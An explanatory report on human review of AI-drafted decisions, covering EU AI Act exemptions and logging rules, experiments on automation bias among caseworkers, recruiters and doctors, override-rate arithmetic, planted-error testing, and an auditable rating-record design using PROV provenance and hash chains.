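Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, on the ground that they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. One exemption covers systems intended to perform "a preparatory task to an assessment", and another covers systems intended to improve the result of work a person has already completed. A system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, even if its task is preparatory.

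An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed most of these duties, along with the Act's rules on keeping logs for high-risk systems. They will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

### When a drafted rating is merely preparatory

SCHUFA's score was preparatory in the everyday sense, because the lender acted last, but the court looked at how lenders used it. The AI Act's exemption, by contrast, depends on what the supplier intends the system to do. So a supplier could sell a tool for "preparing" ratings, and its customers could follow it so closely that a court would treat its output as the decision.

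The Act's preamble gives indexing, searching and translating documents as examples of preparatory tasks. In each, the person still has to supply the answer. If a draft proposes rating a hospital project "amber", the reviewer can finish the rating just by agreeing, so by this measure the draft is not merely preparatory. A draft that gives reasons for a rating the reviewer has already chosen is closer to the exemption for improving completed work.

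When an official relies on an AI-drafted summary, it is harder to tell whether the official made the decision. A neutral list of what each document contains leaves the judgement open, but a summary that includes nine successes and omits the one serious delay largely determines it. OPM's condition addresses this fairly well, since an official who goes back to the underlying record can find the delay, though doing so takes up much of the time the summary was supposed to save.

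### Sixty ratings in 30 minutes

Several of these tests could apply to the following invented case, depending on the country where it happened. Sixty people apply for a job at a government agency, and each submits four pages. An AI system rates every applicant "strong", "possible" or "weak" and adds two sentences of explanation. According to the agency's log, a recruitment official approved all 60 ratings between 16:00 and 16:30 without changing any. The agency then rejects everyone rated "weak".

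| Test | Result on these facts | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Pintarich, majority | The approval is clearly an outward act. She probably also reached a conclusion, since she knew she was approving ratings | Her notes and testimony about what she thought she was doing |
| Pintarich, dissent | Clearly a decision | None needed |
| SCHUFA | Open | How often a "weak" rating has led to rejection across many vacancies |
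| UK, meaningful human involvement | Almost certainly failed if the half-hour was all she spent | Whether she had read the applications earlier, and whether she had the power and training to change a rating |
| UK, intelligence services | Does not apply, though she would pass | None needed |
| US, principal basis | The AI output is the principal basis if she only ratified it | Whether she reviewed the applications themselves |
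| EU AI Act, preparatory exemption | Clearly unavailable, because the system profiles people | None needed |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Does not apply until December 2027 | After that, the system's design and her training, authority and support |

The log shows only that she approved the ratings between 16:00 and 16:30, not when she read the applications. If each application runs to 1,600 words and she reads 250 words a minute, reading all 60 would take about 6.4 hours, so she can't have read them all in that half-hour. She might have read them that morning and the day before, written down her own ratings, and then found that the AI system agreed with her. A record of which applications she opened, and for how long, would do much to show whether she met the UK and US tests.

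The fact that she changed none of the ratings is weaker evidence of habit than it seems. A careful reader who would disagree with 5% of the AI's ratings has only about a 4.6% chance of accepting 60 in a row, but at a disagreement rate of 2%, the chance is about 30%. To tell careful agreement from habit, the agency would need her override rate over several hundred ratings and some idea of how often the system is wrong.

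Under the Pintarich majority's approach, much depends on how little thought is enough to reach a conclusion. Celantano did not know that his letter contained the sentence about interest, whereas this official knew that 60 ratings were on her screen. The trial judge in Pintarich looked for deliberation, assessment or analysis, and an official who pressed "approve all" while on the phone would struggle to show any. But the appeal judges did not have to decide how much thought was enough, because Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest.

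SCHUFA also fits this case imperfectly, because the scorer and the lender were separate organisations. The comparison is close if an outside company runs the rating system, and that company might have to explain its ratings to the applicants. If the agency runs the system itself, a court could ask directly whether the rejection was still solely automated despite the official's approval.

A finding that the decision was automated would give the rejected applicants rights against the agency, or impose extra duties on it. The finding would not settle whether the official had done her job badly. Her manager might have given her half an hour for a day's work, which would put her in much the same position as the operators in Elish's moral crumple zone.

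Few of these tests would apply if the 60 ratings had been of construction projects. The UK test and SCHUFA protect individuals, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include rating projects. The US test might apply if a rating affected public safety. Pintarich concerned an official using a legal power, whereas a UK review team's colour rating is only advice. Few of the tests apply to most loans to companies or most approvals of computer systems either. For such work, any duty to think about an AI draft has to come from more specific rules, such as NIST's requirement that the authorizing official personally accept the risk.

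## Experiments on whether reviewers correct AI advice

Laws and agency rules on human review assume that a person with the time, training and authority to reject an AI draft will notice when it is wrong. Researchers can test this by giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

### Officials, recruiters and bankers

Besides automation bias, reviewers can show selective adherence, which means accepting advice that fits what they already believe and rejecting the rest. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for both in Dutch experiments on public sector decisions. They found no general tendency to trust an algorithm more than a human expert. In one sample, people followed advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype. Civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the experiment came soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm.

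Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen reported in 2023 that frontline officials show selective adherence, trusting AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. A project reviewer with the same habit would accept a green rating for a project they already liked and dispute a red one. The log would contain a healthy number of overrides, but they would all reflect the reviewer's existing opinion.

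In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of a biased AI tool with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. Participants chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done at adding up numbers or repaying money. About a third worked alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had.

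The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic system, which discriminated, as the fair one. Those who worked alone tended to favour women and Germans. The fair system removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans, and the generic system turned the preference for women into a preference for men.

The generic system's preference for men affected who got the jobs and loans even though people often ignored its advice. When the AI clearly graded one applicant higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following the advice. An auditor who saw reviewers overrule a tool in nearly half of such cases might well overestimate how effective their oversight was.

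In interviews afterwards, participants put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission unit, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. However, the experiment used small statistical models that produced grades, so it can't show how people respond to a page of persuasive prose.

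### Thinking before seeing the advice

Delaying the advice is one way to make reviewers think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient for 75% of the meals.

Some participants had no AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation and sometimes its confidence level. The rest used one of three designs called cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick, habitual thinking. They had to ask for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to remove.

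| | No AI | Immediate advice with an explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Immediate advice therefore greatly reduced accuracy when it was wrong. Cognitive forcing recovered nearly half of the lost accuracy, and none of the three forcing designs did significantly better than the others.

But forcing people to think first barely changed accuracy across all meals. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that people were right on roughly 72% of the meals it got right with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. So people who had to think first rejected more bad advice, but probably some good advice too. Whether forcing is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong and which mistakes do more harm.

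Participants also liked and trusted the more effective designs less. On average, forcing was more helpful to people who enjoy mental effort. The participants were online workers judging photographs of food, so the effect may differ in size for officials who will have to defend their decisions.

### Professionals and language models

More recent experiments with professionals have confirmed the main danger, which is that people follow wrong advice on questions they could have answered correctly alone. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. Caseworkers help people apply for food benefits, which have complicated rules on income and expenses. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot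 suggestion beside every question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance so that they could set each chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

Caseworkers working alone got 49% right, and those with a chatbot averaged 70%. To measure the effect of a single wrong suggestion, the researchers compared answers to 35 questions that some participants saw with a wrong suggestion.

| Difficulty of question | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
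|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

The largest loss was on easy questions. Most caseworkers knew those answers, but after a wrong suggestion fewer than a third gave them.

They also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and how accurate it actually was was only 0.04. By their own account, they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and there was no significant difference in agreement between good and bad chatbots. Caseworkers with the best chatbots, which were 96–100% accurate, therefore scored only 76%, much lower than if they had accepted every suggestion.

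Years of experience made little difference to the caseworkers' scores, but specialist skill seems to give some protection. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. The accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they misread most mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

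Both experiments included far more AI errors than a working tool should make. The radiologists' AI was wrong on 12 of the last 40 images, and the worst chatbot was wrong on 21 of 45 questions. Reviewers who see one error a month may be less alert than these participants. Among the caseworkers, 37% also failed a demanding attention check, though the researchers argue that people in busy offices are inattentive too.

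Doctors have shown similar behaviour with language models. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a randomised trial of AI-trained doctors who could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o when making diagnoses. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial compared doctors who received some wrong recommendations with doctors who received only correct ones. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, describes a trial of this kind in which the control group scored 84.9% and the group with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. Part of that gap must come from correct advice helping the control group, so the gap overstates how much flawed advice harms doctors compared with having no AI.

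Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, studied a task closer to ordinary office work than the experiments above, in which no participant edited a draft document. Adjudicators in Colorado decide whether people who have lost their jobs qualify for unemployment benefits, and they often need to question the worker and the employer. The researchers built a tool that suggests topics, such as an accusation that someone fell asleep on a night shift, and drafts questions about them. The adjudicator can edit, delete or add questions before sending them.

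In a randomised trial on real past cases, adjudicators liked the tool and wrote substantially better questions with it than those in the historical records. But colleagues in the trial who worked without AI did just as well, just as quickly. Perhaps everyone took more care because they knew specialists would score their work. If the agency had compared the tool only with its old records, it would have credited the AI with an improvement that people achieved without it. The tool may have made adjudicators more consistent with one another, which matters because a claimant's result could otherwise depend on who handles the file.

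A medical trial gives some reason to doubt that professionals always copy the AI text they see. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a statistical test could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The researchers took this as evidence that the doctors weren't adopting the chatbot's text. But the notes might also have looked alike because the chatbot and the doctors mostly agreed, in which case the trial provides little evidence about what happens when the chatbot is wrong.

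### Green's argument that oversight rules can make things worse

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) makes two criticisms of laws that require a person to check an algorithm's output. First, the vast majority of the evidence suggests people cannot do the checking. Second, the rules create a false sense of security. A government that would hesitate to buy an unreliable tool may buy it if an official has to approve every output. When the tool harms someone, the supplier and the policymakers can blame the official, so they face less accountability than they would without the rule.

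This goes further than Elish's moral crumple zone, because the promise of human review can also be why an organization adopts a flawed system.

His first criticism has held up fairly well since 2021. Wrong advice from newer kinds of AI still misled many of the caseworkers and doctors. But "cannot" is too strong for some kinds of review. *For the record*, a review of AI in clinical documentation, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who remembers the consultation can easily see that the software has written the wrong drug. The same review warns that omissions are harder to find.

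One reply to Green is that human review of AI drafts can be worthwhile even if reviewers aren't good at catching errors. People make mistakes without AI too, so the fair comparison is between people with AI drafts and people alone. The caseworkers' results support this reply. They answered 49% of the questions correctly alone and about 70% with a chatbot. Even the weakest chatbots, which were right 53–73% of the time, raised accuracy to 57%. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, AI improved the diagnoses of 65 students and worsened those of 26.

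The reply is good, but it supports using the tool more than it supports human review. If a tool is much better than the people who use it, they will do better by following it, even if they never catch a mistake, but a rule that describes them as a safeguard is still misleading. The students whose accuracy the AI had lowered and those whose accuracy it had raised both rated it as more influential than students whose accuracy had not changed did, so they apparently could not tell good influence from bad.

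The reply also depends on facts that an agency must establish for each tool. The Colorado adjudicators did no better with AI than without it. For many tools, including Assure Assist, no published results compare the accuracy of final ratings with and without the AI draft. An average can also hide whom the errors harm. A family that loses food benefits because a caseworker followed a wrong suggestion on an easy question is not helped by better answers for other families.

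### What an override rate can show

Suppose three departments each sign 200 AI-drafted project ratings a year. Assume for now that reviewers never change a correct rating and fix every wrong one they notice.

| | Wrong drafts | Share of wrong drafts caught | Wrong ratings signed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 8%, or 16 | Half | 8 | 4% |
| Department B | 2%, or 4 | One in ten | 3.6 | 0.2% |
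| Department C | 8%, or 16 | One in forty | 15.6 | 0.2% |

(The fractions are averages over many years.)

The override rate is the share of drafts that are wrong multiplied by the share of those that reviewers catch. An auditor who sees only "0.2%" therefore can't tell whether the drafts are good or the reviewers are careless. Departments B and C have the same override rate, but C signs more than four times as many wrong ratings. Department A has much better reviewers than B but signs more than twice as many wrong ratings, because its tool is worse.

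Department B is also less safe than it looks. If a software update makes its tool as bad as A's, its reviewers will sign about 14 wrong ratings a year instead of 3.6. Nobody is likely to notice that the tool has become worse, because the override rate will rise only from 0.2% to 0.8%, or from roughly one override every two and a half years to three every two years.

The tools help only if the same people would make more errors without them. If unaided reviewers got 6% of ratings wrong, that would be 12 errors a year, so A and B would both have improved. If they got 3% wrong, that would be six, and A's tool would be making its ratings worse even though its reviewers are diligent.

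The figures from Buçinca and colleagues imply that reviewers do replace some correct draft ratings with wrong ones. If A's reviewers did this to 2% of their correct drafts, they would add nearly four wrong ratings, for a total of almost 12. The override rate would rise to about 5.8%, which a manager might take as a sign of more careful review.

A high override rate can also have nothing to do with errors. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health workers in New York used only 19.4% of the replies that AI had drafted to patients' messages. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no response. Most of the drafts therefore probably went unused because the messages needed no answer, not because someone had caught a mistake.

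### Planting known errors

A department can plant errors to find out whether reviewers approve AI drafts because the drafts are good or because the review is careless. Someone who knows the right answers prepares faulty drafts, mixes them into the reviewers' normal work and counts how many the reviewers correct. The experiments on caseworkers and radiologists used much the same method.

If each department plants 100 faulty drafts, A's reviewers should catch about 50, B's about 10 and C's two or three. Dividing the override rate on ordinary drafts by this catch rate estimates the share of ordinary drafts that are wrong. For B, 0.2% divided by 10% is 2%, and for C, 0.2% divided by 2.5% is 8%. This shows that B needs better reviewers and that C needs both better reviewers and a better tool.

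Both measures require large samples. With only 20 planted errors, B's reviewers would catch none about 12% of the time and C's about 60% of the time, so a department whose reviewers caught none could be either kind. Measuring the override rate takes even more data. At a rate of 0.2%, a department would have to examine about 5,000 ordinary ratings to see ten overrides. A department that signs 200 ratings a year would do better to have experts re-rate a random sample of its finished work from the evidence.

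The planted errors should also resemble the tool's real ones, unlike Axon's sentences about trained squirrels. A useful set for project ratings would include a wrong date, a colour rating that the evidence does not support, and a summary that omits an engineer's warning. The omission is the hardest to catch and probably the most important.

The department should mix in drafts that it knows to be correct, since a reviewer who changed every draft would otherwise seem to catch every planted error. It also needs to withdraw the faulty drafts before anyone acts on them. Reviewers may be more alert if they know that tests happen. That is welcome, but if the tests ever stop, the results will slightly overstate how well reviewers catch errors.

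### Which remedies have evidence

Delaying the AI's advice has the most direct experimental support of the common remedies. Buçinca and colleagues found a clear reduction in overreliance, although people still did worse when the AI was wrong than they would have done alone. For ratings, the simplest version is for the reviewer to record a provisional colour before the software shows its own. This takes time and may annoy people. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can worsen performance. A delay also doesn't help if the reviewer spends it waiting, or if the provisional rating is based on evidence the AI has already summarised.

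The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help reviewers catch bad advice. People in the meal experiment saw explanations and followed bad advice anyway, and the recruiters and bankers saw how the AI had graded each characteristic. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), however, cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. That favours linking to the relevant page of the source document over adding another paragraph of reasons. Gosciak and colleagues recommend exploring word-for-word citations of policy, but had not yet shown that these make caseworkers more accurate.

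Training has weaker evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. The doctors in the ChatGPT trial had training in AI, and *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which doctors who used a language model showed significant automation bias. But the ChatGPT trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show how much worse the doctors would have done without training. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnoses more than teaching people about bias beforehand. Training may still be necessary, because a reviewer who doesn't know what an amber rating means can't correct one.

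None of these experiments tested a second reviewer. If a second person caught half the errors that reached them, department A would sign four wrong ratings instead of eight. But that assumes the two reviewers make different mistakes, and two people who read the same persuasive draft will often miss the same omission. The second reviewer may also trust the first one's signature. Having the second reviewer rate the project without seeing the draft would make them more independent, but it would take about as long as rating the project from scratch.

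Smaller caseloads would plausibly help reviewers catch errors, but the evidence is indirect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier findings that complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance. It also cites a finding that people show less automation bias when they expect to answer to others for their decisions. This gives some support for naming an accountable person, though that person still needs enough time to check the drafts. A department could test the effect of caseload by giving half its reviewers 20 drafts a day and the other half 40, with the same planted errors in both sets.

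## A worked design for a rating record that can be audited

Many of the workflows described so far would leave an auditor with little more than a name and a time. Ordinary software can keep a much better record. This section uses an invented example, the October status report for a hospital records project, which is one of 40 projects that a government department reports on every month. A reviewer in the department's portfolio office, who works outside the project teams, chooses the colour rating, signs the report and is accountable for both.

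### From upload to publication

The report moves through six states, and the software rejects a move by anyone without the right role.

| State | What has happened | Who can move the report here |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The project manager is uploading evidence | Project manager |
| Locked | The list of evidence is final, and the AI tool writes a draft that the reviewer cannot open yet | Project manager |
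| First rating | The reviewer has read the evidence and entered a colour with a short reason | Reviewer |
| Comparison | The reviewer can see the AI's colour and its draft narrative | The software, automatically |
| Signed | The reviewer has edited the narrative, confirmed or changed the colour, and adopted the report | Reviewer |
| Published | Readers can see the report | Publications officer |

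If the project manager finds another document after locking the evidence, the reviewer can reopen the report. The software then keeps the old draft and the first rating but marks both as out of date. Nobody can edit a published report. A correction becomes a new version next to the old one, so readers can compare the two. Such a comparison would have helped readers of Deloitte's report.

The AI tool has its own account, which can only add text to a table of drafts and cannot write to the rating field. A tester can check this in a minute by logging in as the tool, trying to save "amber" as the rating, and confirming that the database rejects the change.

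This rule is easy to break by accident. A form might open with the AI's colour already selected, so the field has to start empty. An AI assistant in the reviewer's browser might also act under the reviewer's login, and their entries would look the same in the database. The software should therefore ask for a fingerprint or a code from the reviewer's phone each time someone saves a rating. Even then, the rule guarantees only that a person entered the colour. The reviewer has to enter a colour before the draft appears because they could otherwise copy it from the draft.

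The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates UK auditors, recommends similar limits in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). Its "scope and authority boundary rules" set out what an AI system may do and when it needs human authorisation. The guidance also describes control points, at which a person reviews an AI agent's partial results or decides whether it may continue. The first rating and the sign-off serve much the same purpose in this design. The FRC warns that a person can make a poor decision at a control point if they lack the relevant knowledge or show automation bias.

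### Three designs and what they cost

The hospital example uses a reviewer-first design, in which the reviewer chooses a colour before seeing the AI's. The department could instead let the AI propose the rating from the start, or use it only to draft the narrative.

Suppose reading the evidence for one project takes 45 minutes and writing the narrative takes 30. Without AI, the 40 reports would take 50 hours a month. The times in the table are also invented.

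| Design | Reviewer's time per report | Time for 40 reports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first: the AI proposes the rating and the narrative | 25 minutes | 17 hours | Nobody knows what the reviewer would have chosen alone |
| Reviewer-first: the reviewer rates, then sees the AI's rating and narrative | 70 minutes | 47 hours | It saves almost no time |
| Narrative-only: the reviewer rates, then the AI drafts the narrative | 60 minutes | 40 hours | There is no second opinion on the colour |

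The AI-first design is fast because the reviewer skips most of the reading. One of the FRC's examples shows why this may not save effort overall. A hypothetical audit firm uses AI to summarise a company's board minutes, but still requires the auditor to read the minutes. A more complex system might have made that unnecessary, but the firm doubts that current models would be reliable enough and concludes that having someone read the minutes is a more efficient way to get the confidence it needs.

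The FRC does not insist on this everywhere. In its other example, an AI tool scores contracts for risk, and auditors test those above a threshold. Nobody checks each contract's classification, so the firm relies heavily on testing the tool beforehand. This is reasonable for a large number of similar contracts, although a risky contract with a low score may go unnoticed, much like a wrongly closed alert at a bank. A department with forty very different projects has less to test the tool on, and each rating matters more.

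The reviewer-first design takes 30 more hours a month than the AI-first design. In return, the department gets two opinions formed separately and, as the experiments on delayed advice suggest, probably some protection against wrong advice. It can also measure the AI's influence. Suppose the reviewer and the tool disagree on 72 of the year's 480 reports, and the reviewer switches to the AI's colour on 50 of them. Experts then rate those 50 projects from the evidence, and agree with the AI on 30 and with the reviewer's first colour on 20. The AI has improved 30 ratings and made 20 worse. The department could not calculate this under the AI-first design, because the reviewer would not have recorded a colour before seeing the AI's. Under either design, it would still need planted errors to find mistakes that both the reviewer and the tool make.

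In the narrative-only design, the AI cannot influence the colour, but its fluent narrative can hide a weak judgement. The reviewer should therefore write a sentence or two explaining the colour before the tool starts, and the software should store this explanation separately from the narrative.

A department could combine the two slower designs. It would use the AI only for narratives, but on ten randomly chosen reports a month, the software would also show the AI's colour after the reviewer had rated the project. The reviewer should not know in advance which ten. The combined design would take about 42 hours a month. At the same rate of disagreement, the department would have only about 18 disagreements a year to study, so several departments would need to pool their results.

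### The provenance record

The record for the October report has nine fields.

| Field | Entry | PROV term |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Drafting tool 3.2, with the identifier of its language model | Agent (software) |
| Instructions | Standard prompt 7, with no additions | Entity (a plan) |
| Source documents | 13 of the 14 uploaded files | Entities |
| Generated text | "Data transfer is on track." Suggested colour: amber | Entity |
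| Edits | Deleted that sentence and added "The old system closes four months before launch" | Activity |
| Rating | First: red. Final: red | Entities |
| Reasons | "There will be no records to load unless the old system stays open, and its owner has not agreed to that" | Entity |
| Signatory | The reviewer's name and post | Agent (person) |
| Time | Evidence locked 09:00, draft finished 09:04, first rating 11:20, AI draft opened 11:21, signed 11:52 | Times of the activities |

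The file the tool missed was a scanned letter in which the old system's owner confirmed the closing date. The tool could not read the scan, so it relied on an optimistic progress report. The reviewer read the letter and chose red. The published report shows a sensible red rating, but the record also shows that the tool was wrong and gives a strong clue as to why.

The last column of the table uses PROV, a standard for describing where things came from, published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in 2013. PROV has three basic terms. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a rating. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as drafting or editing. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity. PROV also has standard names for the links between them. For example, the drafting activity "used" 13 files, and the tool "acted on behalf of" the department.

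A shared vocabulary is most useful when something goes wrong. If the department learns that version 3.2 skips scanned pages, it can search for every published rating that used text from that version and had a scan in its evidence. With ordinary documents, someone would have to open every report.

PROV allows software to be an agent, so a poorly designed record could list the tool and the reviewer as though both were accountable. The signatory field should accept only a person.

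The record should also include every run of the tool. Otherwise a reviewer who wanted an amber rating could run it five times, keep the one draft that suggested amber, and appear to have an independent second opinion. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) leaves it to auditors' professional judgement whether to document each run or only the last. That seems like too much discretion for a rating, since software can save every run automatically.

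### Chained hashes

None of this helps if someone can rewrite the record without being detected. A common protection uses hashes, which are short codes that a standard formula calculates from text of any length. The widely used SHA-256 formula always produces a code of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the text produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same code.

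In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's code from the entry itself and the code before it. With H for the formula:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)

h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

Suppose entry 2 is the reviewer's first rating, and in February somebody changes it from red to amber. An auditor who recalculates h₂ gets a code that does not match the stored one. If the person who changed the rating also replaces h₂, then h₃ no longer matches, and the same happens with each later code they replace, up to the latest entry.

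An administrator with full control of the database could recalculate all the later codes in seconds. The department should therefore send the latest code each evening to someone it does not control, such as its external auditor. To hide the change in February, the administrator would then have to alter the auditor's copy too. Someone who changes an entry before the evening's code goes out could still escape detection.

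A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when it was made. If the reviewer picks a colour without reading anything, the chain will still preserve that colour. It also cannot show events that nobody entered, such as a phone call in which the project's owner asked for amber. It identifies which account made an entry, but not who was using it, so if a colleague borrows the reviewer's login and phone, the entry will carry the reviewer's name.

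### The FRC's three risks and its rules on documentation

The FRC wrote its 2026 guidance for the teams that build AI tools at audit firms. The guidance covers three risks to audit quality, all of which also apply to the hospital report.

- Deficient output means that the tool's text is wrong. The FRC lists invented facts, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. The sentence about data transfer is deficient, and an auditor can find it by comparing the draft with the edits and the list of sources.
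- Misuse of output means that the text is right but the reader treats it as something it is not. In the FRC's example, a tool finds leases in a set of contracts, and the auditor takes its output for a complete summary of them. A project reviewer might do the same with a summary of milestones. The reasons field would give a hint of this if it mentioned nothing but milestones.
- Non-compliant methodology means that the organisation's own procedure falls short of the standards it has to meet. If the department's handbook let reviewers sign after reading only the draft, every record could look complete and every rating could still be unsound. An auditor would have to examine the handbook to see this.

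When an audit firm uses AI, the firm and the engagement partner, who leads the audit, remain fully responsible for the audit's quality, according to a factsheet on the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*.

The UK auditing standard on documentation, ISA (UK) 230, has a test that would suit ratings well. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit should be able to understand from the file what the team did, what it found, and how it reached its significant judgements. For AI tools that carry out audit procedures, the FRC suggests that the file include the tool's version, the prompts or data the team entered, and how the team used the output. The firm can keep information about the tool's development and testing centrally.

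The rules are looser for tools that write first drafts of working papers. The team may not need to mention such a tool if an experienced auditor could understand the work without knowing about it. In the board minutes example, the team records in the file that it used AI and how the output informed its further work and conclusions, but the FRC does not mention keeping the AI's summary. California's rule on keeping the first draft of a police report is stricter.

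The FRC's reason is that too much documentation takes time away from the audit. That makes sense for board minutes, which another auditor can reread. A colour rating depends more on judgement, and an auditor needs to see the draft to know whether the reasons for the rating began as the AI's words.

According to a note on the web version of the FRC's 2025 guidance, an AI tool converted the page from the original document and no human has verified the result. The note is more informative than a general notice that AI helped, because it identifies both the AI's task and the lack of human verification.

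### Logs under the EU AI Act

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require some of this record by law for many high-risk systems, though not for project ratings.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system once it is on the market and check how it operates (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, not for tools that draft benefit decisions. Biometric identification logs must show when each use began and ended, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the match.

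Article 19 requires suppliers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise, and lets financial institutions keep them with their existing regulatory records (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems (activemind.legal).

Six months is short for this purpose. A log from early November could disappear in early May, before an annual audit that starts in June. A department should keep a rating's record at least until the project ends and auditors have had time to examine it. It should also test whether it can retrieve the record. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that companies with retention policies often cannot prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that someone knows how to retrieve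 the logs.

A log can also meet the Act's recording duty without containing much about human review. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed logging software partly to comply with Article 12. Its engineers could trace what its language models had done, but the logs identified only the organisation using the system, not the individual overseer. Identifying the overseer would have meant changing how users log in and might have conflicted with privacy.

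Several papers propose fuller logs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough, and that they should also record the points at which people exercised oversight and who owned the final decision. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance, makes the operator's identity a mandatory field, which Article 12 does not do for most systems. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can satisfy the letter of the logging duty without being evidence of effective oversight, which Article 14 requires separately.

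Logs are harder to use when a tool consists of several AI agents, as Co-Investigator AI does, because no single log captures the whole decision, according to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026). Some AI use may leave no official log. *Right to History* (2026) points out that Article 12 assumes a supplier who controls the log, but an AI agent on someone's own computer has no such supplier. If the reviewer pasted the evidence into a model on a personal laptop and typed out the result, the department's record would show only human writing.

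The Act requires results such as traceability but leaves the technical design open, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains. PROV and hash chains are therefore optional ways to meet its requirements.

### Public registers of tools

Governments also publish registers of the AI tools they use. According to the National Audit Office, UK central government bodies must publish details of algorithmic tools used in decision-making under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. EU public authorities that use high-risk systems must make sure the systems appear in an EU database, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

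Unlike the provenance record, which covers one rating, these registers describe whole tools. A register entry for the department's drafting tool might give its purpose and supplier and describe the reviewer's check of every draft. That entry would cover all 480 reports a year, so it could not show that the tool missed a letter in October. But the public needs the register to learn that the tool exists, because few people would think to ask for the record of a single rating.

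The version number can link a rating's record to information about the tool. CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a UK reference model for public services, has a "no silent updates" rule, which requires an entry in an internal registry for every change to a model. An auditor who finds version 3.2 in the October record could look up who approved it and what tests it had passed. The reference model also calls for a decision log, but that log records decisions about the service, such as whether it may go live, not the individual ratings people make with it.

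### What an auditor could find out

An auditor could answer at least five questions about the hospital report from its record.

1. Did the reviewer choose a colour before seeing the AI's? The times show that the first rating came a minute before the reviewer opened the draft.
2. Which sentences did the AI write, and what did the reviewer change? The auditor can compare the stored draft with the signed report.
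3. Did the tool read all the evidence? It missed one file out of 14.
4. Had the department approved the version and the instructions that produced the draft? The auditor can check both against the internal registry.
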